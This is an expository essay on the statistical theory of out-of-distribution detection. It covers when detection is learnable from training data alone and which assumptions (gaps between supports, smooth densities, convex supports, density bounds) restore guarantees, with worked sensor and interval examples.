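Together with the result of Blanchard and colleagues, this means that choosing coordinates for a density threshold amounts to choosing a Q, because the threshold is optimal for the Q that is uniform in those coordinates. After the change to Φ(x), that Q is P itself, so the threshold has no power.

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data, the result of anomaly detection should not depend on the coordinates. In a commentary, appliedAI TransferLab argues that this requirement is too strong. In its example, scientists know that a particle's state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, except in one interval where the density is half as high. They want to find the interval, but their instrument can only show which of two particles has the higher state. For each particle, they record the share of others with lower states. These shares are uniformly distributed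 wherever the interval is, so the scientists cannot locate it even with unlimited data.

The commentary concludes that density thresholds need explicit assumptions, for example that anomalies are rare, overlap little with normal data and are spread out rather than clustered. This seems the more practical position, but "spread out" only has meaning in particular coordinates, so the engineer still has to justify the choice of coordinates using knowledge of the application.

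Zhang and colleagues reply to Le Lan and Dinh that a change of coordinates cannot move an input into the support of P. If x is outside the support, its density is zero in both the old and new coordinates, below that of every input in the support. The objection therefore applies only to shifted inputs within the support.

### Which assumptions restore a guarantee?

One way to obtain a guarantee is to specify a family of possible shifted distributions Q. *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses* (Zhang, Ramdas and Wang, 2023) cites a 1955 theorem by Charles Kraft. Suppose the in-distribution P and every Q in the family have densities with respect to a common measure. Then some possibly randomized rule has power at least ε above its false positive rate for every Q if and only if every mixture of the Qs is at a total variation distance of at least ε from P.

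The mixtures matter because a rule's power against a mixture is the average of its powers against the components. If its power exceeds its false positive rate by at least ε for every component, the same is true for every mixture. The total variation limit then requires every mixture to be at least ε away from P. No rule can achieve such a margin against every stuck value of the sensor, because an even mixture of all the stuck values is P, even though each one is at distance 1 from P.

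How much a family helps depends on what it leaves open. Let P be N(0, 1):

- **Known direction.** If Q is N(μ, 1) with μ at least 1, flagging x > 1.645 is optimal at α = 5% whatever μ is, and its power is at least 26%.
- **Unknown direction.** If Q is either N(1, 1) or N(−1, 1), the even mixture of the two is only 0.21 from P, although each one is 0.38 away. At α = 5%, the best guaranteed power is 17%, which the density threshold |x| > 1.96 achieves.

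Not knowing the direction of the shift lowers power far more in high dimensions. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent draws from N(0, 1), the number of pixels in a 100-by-100 greyscale image, and Q shifts the mean by four standard deviations in some direction. If the engineer knows the direction, a detector with α = 5% has 99% power. If the shift could be in any direction, the best power such a detector can guarantee is about 6%, which the engineer gets by flagging the inputs farthest from the origin.

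Simply requiring Q to be far from P may not help. El-Yaniv and Nisenson consider the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a finite set of inputs is

D(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

A lower bound on D(Q‖P) is more useful than one on D(P‖Q), because it requires Q to put enough weight on inputs that are rare under P. D(P‖Q) becomes infinite if Q never produces some input that P can produce, so an opponent can make it as large as required by avoiding the inputs that the detector flags.

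For the graded scans, if D(Q‖P) is at least 2, using natural logarithms, then Q must produce bright scans at least 74% of the time. Flagging bright scans therefore guarantees at least 74% power with a 5% false positive rate. But when P is continuous, a lower bound on the divergence doesn't guarantee any power either. Q can be concentrated on a tiny interval of inputs that the detector accepts, so that its divergence is arbitrarily large and the detector still never flags it.

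The other sufficient assumption is that P and Q have disjoint supports. Flagging every input where p(x) = 0 is then a perfect test. It requires knowing only P and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh doubt that this assumption is realistic, since even slight Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density. But detection can still work if there is a gap between the supports before noise is added. Suppose a working sensor's true readings lie between 0 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to them. Flagging measurements below −0.05 or above 1.05 causes a false alarm less than once in three million readings. If a broken sensor's true readings are always below −0.1 or above 1.1, the rule misses them equally rarely. If they can be as close as 1.001, the rule may miss nearly all of them, so with noise the engineer has to assume a minimum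 gap.

Both guarantees also depend on knowing P. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* proves that disjoint supports are not enough in general when an algorithm has to learn P from samples.

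## Why are training data alone not enough?

Disjoint supports allow perfect detection if the engineer knows P exactly, but real engineers have only n training inputs drawn from P. They have no inputs from Q and usually do not know the prevalence δ. Even if n grows without limit, this information is often not enough.

### What is a learnable detection problem?

Fang, Li and colleagues gave the question a precise form in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). An algorithm takes n training inputs and outputs a rule h from a hypothesis class H, which is the set of rules it can choose from. For example, H could contain every rule that a neural network of a certain size can represent. If the rule only flags or accepts inputs, its error rate on the test mixture is

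R(h) = (1 − δ)α(h) + δβ(h),

where α(h) is the false positive rate and β(h) is the miss rate, or one minus the power. If the rule also sorts the accepted inputs into classes, the first term includes inputs from P that it puts in the wrong class.

Detection is learnable under risk for a family of pairs P, Q if there is an algorithm A such that

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

for every pair in the family and every δ, where ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. Here S is a training set of n draws from P, E is the average over training sets, and inf R(h) is the lowest error that rules in H can reach or approach. The same bound ε(n) has to hold for all pairs.

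This is the standard definition of learnability in machine learning, except that one class is missing from the training data. Fang and colleagues focus on families that allow every δ, because inputs drawn from P contain no information about δ.

The definition compares the algorithm only with the rules in H. If H contains only the rule "flag nothing", detection is learnable because the algorithm always outputs the best rule in H, even though that rule never detects an out-of-distribution input.

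Fang and colleagues added a version for the AUC in 2024. The algorithm ranks inputs from most to least familiar, and its expected AUC has to approach the best AUC in a class of rankings. This version omits the prevalence because it has no effect on the AUC.

### The linear condition

For a fixed rule, the error is a straight line in δ, running from α(h) at δ = 0 to β(h) at δ = 1. The algorithm's output cannot depend on δ, so its expected error is also a straight line, whatever the value of n. If detection is learnable, these lines approach the lowest achievable error at every δ. A limit of straight lines is straight, so the lowest error must satisfy

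inf R(h) = (1 − δ) inf α(h) + δ inf β(h) for every δ.

Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. The left side is never smaller than the right, since no rule has a lower false positive rate or miss rate than the lowest in the class. The two sides are equal only if a single rule can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest miss rate.

If the linear condition holds and a rule's error at δ = ½ is within ε of the lowest, the rule's excess false positive rate and excess miss rate average at most ε. Neither excess is then more than 2ε, so the rule's error is within 2ε of the lowest at every δ. For a single pair P and Q, the condition is also sufficient for learnability, because the algorithm can ignore the data and output such a rule, choosing a smaller ε as n grows.

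The 2022 paper illustrates the condition with an energy-based detector, which computes a score from a classifier's outputs. Fang and colleagues trained it on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 inputs, and each time its estimated risk was a straight line when plotted against δ. The lowest achievable risk was also a straight line when P and Q did not overlap, but it was a bent line when they did, and no straight line can match a bent one.

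### Overlapping distributions

Let the in-distribution P be uniform on [0, 2] and the out-of-distribution Q be uniform on [1, 3], with a fraction δ of test points drawn from Q. Both have density ½ between 1 and 2, so some mistakes there are unavoidable. Flagging every point in that interval adds (1 − δ)/2 to the error, and accepting every point adds δ/2. The lowest possible error is therefore min(δ, 1 − δ)/2.

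| Prevalence δ | Flag x > 2 | Flag x > 1.5 | Flag x > 1 | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | 25% | 5% | 5% |

Flagging x > 2 causes no false alarms, and flagging x > 1 misses no out-of-distribution points. The linear condition therefore requires the lowest error to be zero for every δ, but it is 25% at δ = 50%.

No compromise between these two rules keeps the excess error small for every δ. A rule that flags a share f of the overlap has a false positive rate of f/2 and a miss rate of (1 − f)/2. Its excess error approaches f/2 as δ approaches 0, and (1 − f)/2 as δ approaches 1. At least one of these limits is 25 percentage points or more. Knowing P and Q exactly would not change this, because the best rule also depends on δ.

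Fang and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever a family contains an overlapping pair and H contains both rules with false positive rates arbitrarily close to zero and rules with miss rates arbitrarily close to zero. Most practical classes meet the condition on H because they include rules that accept almost everything and rules that flag almost everything.

If the family contains all pairs of distributions, detection is unlearnable for every H in which two rules disagree about whether to flag some input x. The proof puts both P and Q entirely on x. One rule then has no false alarms and the other has no misses, but at δ = 50% every rule is wrong half the time. P and Q are identical here, so there is no shift to detect, but the argument also works if 10% of Q lies elsewhere. The lowest error at δ = 50% is then at least 45%, while the linear condition would require at most 5%.

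These theorems concern the total number of errors, so they do not rule out holding the false positive rate at 5%, which requires no knowledge of δ. In the example above, flagging x > 1.9 achieves that rate with 55% power, the highest possible at that rate. Fang and colleagues suggest that detection may be unlearnable when the shifted inputs closely resemble the training inputs, as when a detector trained on CIFAR-10 has to flag the similar photographs in CIFAR-100. Even if the two datasets overlap, the theorem does not show that a detector would perform badly on them.

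### The AUC counterpart

Under AUC, a single pair of distributions P and Q is always learnable, even if the two overlap. The difficulty comes from having to use the same ranking against different Qs.

A ranking's AUC against a mixture of two shifted distributions is the weighted average of its AUCs against each of them. By the same reasoning as before, learnability requires the best AUC against the mixture to equal the weighted average of the two best AUCs. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition under AUC.

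Suppose P is still uniform on [0, 2], but Q may be uniform on either [1, 3] or [−1, 1]. The best AUC against each is 0.875. An even mixture of the two is uniform on [−1, 3]. Half of its inputs lie outside P's support, so a ranking can place all of them below the inputs from P. The other half have the same distribution as P, so no ranking does better than chance on them. The best AUC against the mixture is therefore 0.75, and any ranking falls at least 0.125 short of the best AUC against at least one of the two Qs. We cannot tell from the training data which Q to prepare for, because the data come from P in both cases.

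Fang and colleagues prove that, for unrestricted distributions, detection is unlearnable under AUC if two rankings in the class put some pair of inputs, x and x′, in opposite orders. Suppose P produces x and x′ equally often, while Q produces only one of them. Ranking Q's input as less familiar gives an AUC of 0.75, and the opposite order gives 0.25. Whatever ranking the algorithm chooses, its AUC averages 0.5 over the two possible Qs.

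### Disjoint supports and limited hypothesis classes

In the examples so far, detection fails even if the algorithm knows P. When the supports are disjoint, detection can fail only because the algorithm has to learn P or because H contains no suitable rule.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a common measure of the size of a hypothesis class. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can divide into flagged and accepted inputs in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule accepts readings within some interval and flags all others. Given any two readings, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. Given three readings, no interval can contain the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension of this class is 2.

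In ordinary two-class learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a class of rules is learnable. For detection, Fang and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension makes the family of all disjoint pairs unlearnable under two mild conditions. For every input, the class must contain a rule that flags it, and there must be no upper limit on how many inputs its rules can accept.

Detectors that accept a single interval can violate the linear condition. Suppose P produces 0 and 2 equally often, and Q always produces 1. Accepting everything from 0 to 2 causes no false alarms, and accepting only 0 misses nothing from Q. No interval does both, so at δ = 50% the lowest error is 25%, while the linear condition would require zero.

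The general proof also relies on a division that the class cannot make. Suppose a single rule in the class accepts every input in a set larger than the VC dimension. The class must then lack a rule for at least one way of dividing the set into accepted and flagged inputs. Let P be spread evenly over the inputs to accept, and let Q always produce the same one of the inputs to flag. The class has a rule that accepts every input in the first group and, for each input in the second group, a rule that flags it. Learnability would require a single rule that accepts the whole first group and flags the whole second group, which is the division the class lacks.

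Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, so the theorem applies to them too. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUC.

In the interval example, H is too small to include a perfect rule, which would accept 0 and 2 but flag 1. An unlimited hypothesis class might therefore seem to solve the problem.

### Disjoint supports with any hypothesis class

Konstantin Garov and Kamalika Chaudhuri show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) that detection is unlearnable for the family of all disjoint pairs of distributions P and Q, even if the algorithm can output any rule and is told δ in advance. The result also holds under non-uniform learnability, a notion they introduce that allows the number of training inputs needed to depend on P and Q.

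Suppose that the working sensor from earlier sections produces readings spread evenly over [0, 1], except perhaps for a tiny gap of values that it never produces. A broken sensor is stuck at the value in the centre of that gap. The supports of the working and broken sensors' readings are disjoint, so someone who knew where the gap was would have a perfect test. But if the gap is one millionth wide, even a sensor without a gap would produce no readings there in 99.9% of training sets of 1,000 readings. The training data therefore provide almost no information about where the gap is, or whether it exists.

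The proof begins by running the algorithm on a sensor without a gap. Even if the algorithm determines when to stop collecting data, there is some number M of readings by which it has almost certainly stopped. The next step is to add a gap much narrower than 1/M. Wherever the gap is, the training data and the resulting rule have almost the same distribution as before.

Suppose the algorithm's expected error never exceeds λ. If the broken sensor is stuck at y, the error is at least δ times the probability that the rule accepts y. That probability can therefore be at most about λ/δ, for every y between 0 and 1. Averaging over y, the rule accepts at most a share λ/δ of normal readings and flags the rest. The false alarms alone then give an error of at least (1 − δ)(1 − λ/δ), so

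λ ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − λ/δ), which simplifies to λ ≥ δ(1 − δ).

No algorithm can guarantee an expected error below this floor, which is 25% at δ = 50% and 9% at δ = 10%. (The paper's formula for the loss, as printed, counts correct answers, but its theorems are about errors.)

When δ = 10%, flagging nothing gives an error of 10%, and no rule has a lower average error over all positions of the gap. If a rule accepts an average share a of normal readings, its average error is about (1 − δ)(1 − a) + δa. This is never less than min(δ, 1 − δ), the error of the better of two useless rules, flagging everything and flagging nothing.

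This is a worst-case result, in which an opponent chooses the gap after seeing the algorithm. A real sensor is unlikely to have such a gap and then get stuck inside it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because nobody chooses benchmarks adversarially, and that a theory of average performance might give better results. That seems plausible, but it means that these detectors rely both on disjoint supports and on some regularity in P or Q that rules out such gaps.

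### A refuted conjecture

Fang and colleagues studied a condition they call compatibility. It requires that, for each P, a single rule in H is nearly optimal both for P and for every Q the family pairs with it. They proved that the condition is necessary and sufficient when the inputs are bounded and the family contains finitely many Ps. In 2022 they conjectured that it is also sufficient for other families if H is learnable in the ordinary sense, which a finite VC dimension guarantees.

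The sensor with a gap is a counterexample. Let H contain the rules that accept every reading in [0, 1] except one. H has VC dimension 1 because no rule in it flags two readings in [0, 1]. If the gap is centred on y, the rule that flags only y within [0, 1] has no false alarms and no misses. Every pair therefore has a perfect rule, so the compatibility condition holds, but no algorithm can reliably find y from the training data.

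Garov and Chaudhuri use a slightly different construction. They let the broken sensor get stuck anywhere in the gap and move the gap's probability to a separate point outside [0, 1], which the rules in this H would flag. The proof still works if we place the stuck value at the centre and spread the probability over the rest of [0, 1], and the example then meets the compatibility condition exactly as Fang and colleagues stated it.

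### No free lunch

In ordinary machine learning, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no algorithm can learn from limited data if every way of labeling the inputs is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a version of this theorem for out-of-distribution detection.

Suppose there are 300 possible inputs. P is spread evenly over 200 of them, chosen at random, and Q is spread evenly over the other 100. If a training set contains 100 different inputs from P, the remaining 200 are half from P and half from Q, and the training set gives no way to tell which are which. Accepting them all misses every shifted input, for an error of δ, while flagging them all flags half of P, for an error of (1 − δ)/2. No other choice has a lower expected error than the better of these two. Repeated inputs in the training set make the problem harder because they leave more of P unseen.

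The same calculation works for any n if there are at least 3n possible inputs. The expected error that an algorithm can guarantee is then never below

min(δ, (1 − δ)/2),

which is 25% at δ = 50% and 10% at δ = 10%.

The theorem covers every family of pairs (P, Q) that meets two conditions. First, there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that the family can divide between the supports of P and Q in every possible way. Second, the family allows any probabilities within those supports. For such a family, no single sample size is enough for all pairs, whatever the hypothesis class.

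This can happen even when P and Q are far apart. However the readings 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on are divided between P and Q, the two supports are at least 2 units apart. But for any particular P that produces only such readings, enough training data will solve the problem. An algorithm that accepts only readings it has already seen never accepts a shifted one, and its false positive rate falls to zero as n grows. That approach fails for the sensor with a gap, because a continuous P almost never produces the same reading twice.

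Fang and colleagues prove that all disjoint pairs are learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and H is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but this is little help in practice. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image with 256 levels per colour value can take more than 10^7000 forms. By the counting argument above, the floor remains until the training set contains more than a third of that number.

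### When does it help to know the prevalence?

If H contains a perfect rule for every pair in the family, knowing δ makes no difference to whether detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this by converting an algorithm that works for one known δ into one that works for all. Running the original algorithm until its total error is below ε times the smaller of δ and 1 − δ keeps both the false positive rate and the miss rate below ε. For example, if the algorithm works at δ = 1%, a total error of 0.01% guarantees that it misses at most 1% of shifted inputs and flags at most about 0.01% of normal ones. The resulting rule has an error of at most 1% at any prevalence. However, reaching such a low total error may take many more training inputs.

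If the distributions overlap, knowing δ can make an unlearnable problem learnable. Suppose P is uniform on [a, a + 2] and Q is uniform on [a + 1, a + 3], and the algorithm has to learn a from the training data. If δ is known to be 10%, the algorithm can flag everything above the largest training reading. This gives an expected false positive rate of 1/(n + 1) and misses at most half of Q. With 99 training readings, the expected error is at most 5.9%, compared with 5% for the best possible rule. If δ is known to be 90%, the algorithm can flag everything more than 1 above the smallest training reading, and the expected error is again at most 5.9%. But if δ is unknown, the algorithm has to use one rule for both cases, and more training data would not help it choose between them.

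## Which assumptions make detection learnable?

No algorithm can solve the example of the sensor with a hidden gap. Detection becomes learnable if the engineer can assume that P has no such gaps or that Q can't concentrate inside them. The amount of training data needed varies with the assumption, and under some assumptions it depends on P, which is unknown.

### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

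In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two standards of learnability. Under both, the algorithm's error must come within ε of the lowest possible error with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size achieves this for every pair P, Q in the family. It is non-uniformly learnable if an algorithm achieves it by drawing as many training inputs as it needs, provided it always stops eventually. An engineer then can't tell in advance how much data the algorithm will need, but knows there is enough once it stops.

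In the earlier example with even numbers, how much data the algorithm needs depends on P, because it accepts only readings that appeared in its training data. If P produces K different numbers equally often, the algorithm needs about 460 readings to bring its expected false positive rate down to 1% when K is 100, and about 4.6 million when K is a million. If K has no upper limit, no single sample size is enough for every P.

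The algorithm can still determine when to stop by testing its rule on fresh training inputs. If the rule's false positive rate were 1% or more, the chance that 299 fresh inputs all pass would be less than 5%. If the algorithm repeats this check, it has to make it stricter each time to keep the total chance of accepting such a rule below 5%.

Such a check measures false alarms but not misses, because the training data contain nothing from Q. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore require the assumptions to control the misses. They prove that detection is non-uniformly learnable if, as n grows, some procedure's miss rate tends to zero uniformly over all pairs and its false alarm rate tends to zero for each pair.

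### Accepting only what no candidate Q could produce

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a general procedure that takes every pair (P, Q) in the family whose P could have produced the training inputs, and accepts an input only if none of the Qs in those pairs could produce it. The true Q is among them, so the procedure never misses a shifted input. Its only errors are false alarms, so for each family we only need to show that these become rare as n grows.

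Assuming only that the in-distribution P and the out-distribution Q have disjoint supports does not make detection learnable. For any input outside the training set, some candidate Q always produces that input. A detector that must guard against every candidate Q can therefore accept only the training inputs, which makes it useless if P is continuous.

A similar but much older procedure comes from the theory of learning from positive examples, where an algorithm sees only members of an unknown region. Suppose the engineer has a list of candidate regions, and that P can be any distribution inside one of them and Q any distribution outside it. The procedure accepts the intersection of all the listed regions that contain the training data. In this setting, detection is uniformly learnable exactly when the class of all finite intersections of listed regions has a finite VC dimension. *Surprises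 in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates this theorem from Mihaly Gereb-Graus's 1989 thesis.

This explains why a finite VC dimension of the list itself is not enough. In the counterexample to the conjecture, each region leaves out one point of [0, 1], but intersections of these regions can leave out any finite set of points, so the VC dimension of the intersections is infinite. Intersections of half-planes also have infinite VC dimension. Given any finite number of points on a circle, a half-plane can leave out any one of them and contain the rest, so intersections of half-planes can leave out any subset. Intersections of intervals on a line have finite VC dimension, because the intersection of two intervals is either another interval or empty.

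Under the theorem, the algorithm can output any region, including one not on the list. Suppose the list is {0, 1} and {0, 2}, and P always produces 0. Accepting only 0 is a perfect rule. An algorithm that has to output a listed region must also accept 1 or 2, and it has no way to determine which of them Q might produce. For one of the two possible Qs, it therefore misses at least half of the shifted inputs.

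The main result of Ben-David and colleagues is an exact condition for this restricted case. The list must have finite VC dimension, and for every η > 0 there must be a number M that works for all training sets. For any training set, there must be M listed regions that all contain the data, chosen so that any input excluded by at least one listed region containing the data lies in at most a share η of the M. Picking one of the M at random then accepts any particular shifted input with probability at most η. The condition is relevant to detectors with a fixed architecture because they can't output arbitrary regions.

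### A known gap between the supports

Suppose that every input P can produce is more than τ away from every input Q can produce, and that the engineer knows τ. The detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training input and flags it otherwise. It never misses a shifted input, because the training inputs come from P and are therefore all more than τ away from any input Q can produce. If the family contains all pairs with this gap, the general procedure outputs this same rule.

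To see how fast the false alarms disappear, suppose P produces readings in [0, 1] and τ = 0.1. Ten cells of width 0.1 cover the interval. If a cell contains a training reading, every point in the cell is within 0.1 of that reading, so the detector accepts the whole cell. False alarms can therefore come only from cells with no training readings.

A cell with probability p under P contains none of n training readings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected false positive rate. Whatever p is,

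p(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ pe⁻ᵖⁿ ≤ 1/(en).

The ten cells together contribute at most 10/(en), which is about 1% at n = 368. This holds for every P on [0, 1].

Far fewer readings are enough for most Ps. If P is uniform, the expected false positive rate is 0.02% after 50 readings. But the bound is fairly tight for the worst P. If P produces each of the nine values 0.11, 0.22, …, 0.99 with probability 1/368 and otherwise produces 0, the expected false positive rate after 368 readings is 0.9%.

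The number of training inputs needed grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, a cell's diagonal is √d times its side, so the side must shrink to τ/√d for one training input to cover the cell. With τ = 0.1, the unit square needs 225 cells, and the bound falls to 1% at about 8,300 training inputs. The unit cube needs 5,832 cells and about 215,000 inputs, and ten dimensions need about 10¹⁵ cells and 4 × 10¹⁶ inputs. But only cells where P has positive probability count, so far fewer inputs are needed if P is confined to a thin part of the space.

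Garov and Chaudhuri give a general version for any P whose support has diameter below a known R. At most about M = (2√d R/τ)^d cells cover the support, and (M/ε) ln(M/ε) training inputs keep the false positive rate below ε with probability at least 1 − ε. Detection is therefore uniformly learnable. Fang and colleagues had noted a similar result for nearest-neighbour detectors, but they required the whole input space to be bounded, including the part Q uses.

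If no bound R is known, detection is only non-uniformly learnable, as in the example with even numbers. The algorithm can estimate a suitable R from the data. For a target of 1% error with 95% probability, it draws one training input, then 738 more, and forms a ball centered on the first whose radius is the distance to the farthest of the others. With at least 97.5% probability, this ball contains 99.5% of P. The algorithm then applies the bounded method inside the ball and flags the remaining 0.5%. The number of further inputs it needs depends on the ball's size.

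An engineer who is unsure about τ can safely choose a smaller value. Halving it to 0.05 in the interval example doubles the number of cells and raises the number of readings to 736. If τ is too large, the detector may accept shifted inputs no matter how much training data it has.

The radius can also shrink as data accumulate, for example as 1/√n for readings in [0, 1]. The false positive rate still tends to zero, and for any fixed pair with a positive gap, the radius eventually becomes smaller than the gap. The error therefore tends to zero even for the sensor with a hidden gap. If the gap is one millionth wide and the sensor gets stuck at its centre, the radius becomes small enough after about four trillion readings. But the engineer doesn't know the width of the gap, so they can never tell when the detector is good enough. This is why the result doesn't contradict the proof that the problem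 is not even non-uniformly learnable.

Statisticians call this weaker property consistency. Ben-David and colleagues show that the distinction also matters for algorithms restricted to a list of regions. In their version of non-uniform learning, the sample size can depend on the true region but not on how P is distributed inside it. They construct one list that allows consistency but not non-uniform learning, and another that allows non-uniform but not uniform learning. Both lists have VC dimension 1.

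### Smooth densities

Supports can be disjoint without being separated by a known gap. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is still learnable if either P or Q has a density that can't change too quickly. A density f is Hölder continuous if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ

for all x and y, where the engineer has to know C and γ. With γ = 1, this simply limits the slope of the density to C.

Suppose first that Q's density has a slope of at most 10. This rules out a sensor stuck at a single value, because the density must spread over an interval at least 0.63 wide. Q's density is also zero wherever P can produce readings, so it is at most 10τ within a distance τ of any such reading. Let the detector divide [0, 1] into 1,000 equal cells and accept every cell that contains a training reading. Every point in an accepted cell is within 0.001 of a training reading, so Q's density there is at most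 0.01. The accepted cells have a total length of at most 1, so the miss rate is at most 1%. By the same bound as before, about 37,000 readings bring the expected false positive rate down to 1%, a hundred times as many as a gap of 0.1 requires.

Now suppose that P's density has the limited slope and Q can be anything outside P's support. A narrow gap in the sensor's readings then becomes easy to notice. If the density is about 1 and falls to zero at the gap, it must start falling about 0.1 away on each side. Among 1,000 readings, only about 100 would then lie within 0.1 of the gap, instead of about 200.

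The detector therefore accepts only cells that contain many training readings. With 4,000 cells, any cell that Q can reach has a probability of at most 6.25 × 10⁻⁷ under P. Cells with less than four times that probability contain at most 1% of P in total, so the detector can flag all of them. With 54 million readings, it can set the cutoff at 68 readings per cell. With 95% probability, it then accepts no cell that Q can reach and flags at most 1% of P. Under the gap of 0.1, the same guarantee would need about 5,300 readings. Both figures come from deliberately crude bounds, but estimating P's density clearly takes more data than finding where its readings fall.

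This second detector is a density threshold, and here it works for every Q outside P's support. However, C, like τ, depends on the coordinates.

If P's support has a known bound, both kinds of smoothness make detection uniformly learnable. Without a known bound, detection is only non-uniformly learnable, because P can spread its probability smoothly over any number of distant intervals.

### Convex supports

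A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If P's support is convex, it must contain the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest convex set containing them. A detector that accepts the hull and flags everything else never misses a shifted input, as long as the shifted distribution's support is disjoint from P's.

The detector flags a new input from P only if it lies outside the hull of the n training inputs, and any such input is a corner of the hull of all n + 1 inputs. Since each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the new one, the expected false positive rate is at most the expected number of corners divided by n + 1. On a line, the hull has at most two corners, the smallest and largest inputs. The rate is therefore at most 2/(n + 1), or 1% with 199 training inputs, and detection on a line is uniformly learnable without assuming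 a gap, a density or a bound on the support.

In two dimensions, nearly every input can be a corner. Suppose P puts almost all its probability evenly on the edge of a disc and the rest inside it. Every training input on the edge is then a corner of the hull, so the hull covers almost none of P, however many training inputs there are. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no other algorithm can succeed either. The argument is the same as for the sensor with a gap, except that it cuts a thin slice off the disc, and Q always produces a point on the edge of that slice. Their printed construction moves the slice's probability to a point outside the disc, which makes P's support non-convex. Spreading that probability over the rest of the disc instead keeps the support convex, and the proof still works.

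Requiring P to have a density excludes this example, because the edge of a convex set has zero area. With enough training inputs, the hull then contains any given point strictly inside P's support. A point is outside the hull only if some line through it has no training inputs on one side, and when the point is strictly inside the support, both sides of every line through it have positive probability under P. For a P spread evenly over a disc, the hull of about 6,200 inputs has around 62 corners, so the false positive rate is about 62/6,200, or 1%.

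Detection is only non-uniformly learnable in this case, even if the support is bounded. P can put nearly all its probability in a thin ring just inside the edge of the disc, and the thinner the ring, the more samples can be drawn while almost every one is still a corner of their hull. High dimensions make the hull even less useful. If every pixel in an image is either black or white, every distinct image is a corner, so a detector based on the hull would flag every image not in its training set.

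The table collects these results. All rows assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | What the detector accepts | No bound on P's support | Known bound on P's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Gap of more than τ | Inputs within τ of a training input | Non-uniform | Uniform |
| Smooth Q | Small cells with any training inputs | Non-uniform | Uniform |
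| Smooth P | Small cells with many training inputs | Non-uniform | Uniform |
| Convex support of P, one dimension | Everything between the smallest and largest training inputs | Uniform | Uniform |
| Convex support of P, two or more dimensions | – | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Convex support and a density for P, two or more dimensions | Convex hull of the training inputs | Non-uniform | Non-uniform |

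### Finite inputs and finite lists

Fang and colleagues obtain positive results from different assumptions. One is that there are only finitely many possible inputs, as in the previous section. With K possible inputs and n training examples, accepting only the inputs seen in training gives an expected false positive rate of at most K/(en), so a digital sensor with 1,000 possible readings again needs about 37,000 training examples for a 1% bound. If the hypothesis class H contains the rule "accept everything" and can flag any given input, they prove that all disjoint pairs in this setting are learnable exactly when H contains every possible rule, except possibly "flag everything". A sufficiently large neural network can represent all of these rules on a finite input space.

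For families with finitely many possible training distributions, the compatibility condition from the previous section is enough to make detection learnable. The algorithm can identify P from the training data and output the rule that is nearly optimal for P and all its Qs. Suppose P is uniform on either [0, 1] or [0, 2], and Q can be anything outside P's support. The detector accepts [0, 1] until a training reading above 1 appears, and [0, 2] from then on. If P is uniform on [0, 2], the chance that no such reading appears among the first ten is about 0.1%. The list of Ps has to be finite because an infinite list can contain Ps that are arbitrarily hard to tell apart, like the sensors with ever narrower gaps.

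Fang and colleagues argue that this case is realistic because researchers have only finitely many training datasets. But each dataset is an i.i.d. sample from a distribution, and a sample of 50,000 photographs is compatible with infinitely many distributions P. The theorem applies only if the engineer can list the candidate distributions and knows a good rule for each.

### Densities with upper and lower limits

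The third result from Fang and colleagues assumes that the even mixture of P and Q has a density between 1/b and b everywhere, for some constant b. The density is defined relative to a fixed measure of volume, such as length on [0, 1], and the total volume must be finite. Under these assumptions, detection is learnable if H has a finite VC dimension (or its equivalent for several classes) and contains a perfect rule for every pair.

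To see why, let A be the smallest-volume region in H that contains all the training inputs, and let T be P's true region.

1. With enough training data, the finite VC dimension ensures that at most a share ε of P lies outside A.
2. P's density on T is at least 2/b, so the part of T outside A has a volume of at most bε/2.
3. A is no larger than T, so the part of A outside T has at most that volume too.
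4. Q's density is at most 2b, so A contains at most 2b × bε/2 = b²ε of Q.

If b = 3 and ε = 0.1%, the miss rate is at most 0.9%. The upper limit on Q's density prevents Q from concentrating in a small region that the detector wrongly accepts. The lower limit is a stranger requirement because it forces Q to cover all the space that P leaves empty. For images, Q would have to include every kind of random noise.

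*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) shows that the lower limit is unnecessary. Its theorem assumes that the algorithm also receives samples from a reference distribution D, and that the test mixture M satisfies M(S) ≤ D(S)/σ for every region S and a known σ. For example, if σ = ½ and δ = 10%, Q can put at most 20 times as much probability on a region as D does. If the true region belongs to a class with a finite VC dimension, the number of samples needed from P and D is roughly proportional to that dimension divided by (εσ)². Half-planes, which are not learnable from training data alone, become learnable. The theorem also covers a weaker version of the assumption, but it then requires more samples.

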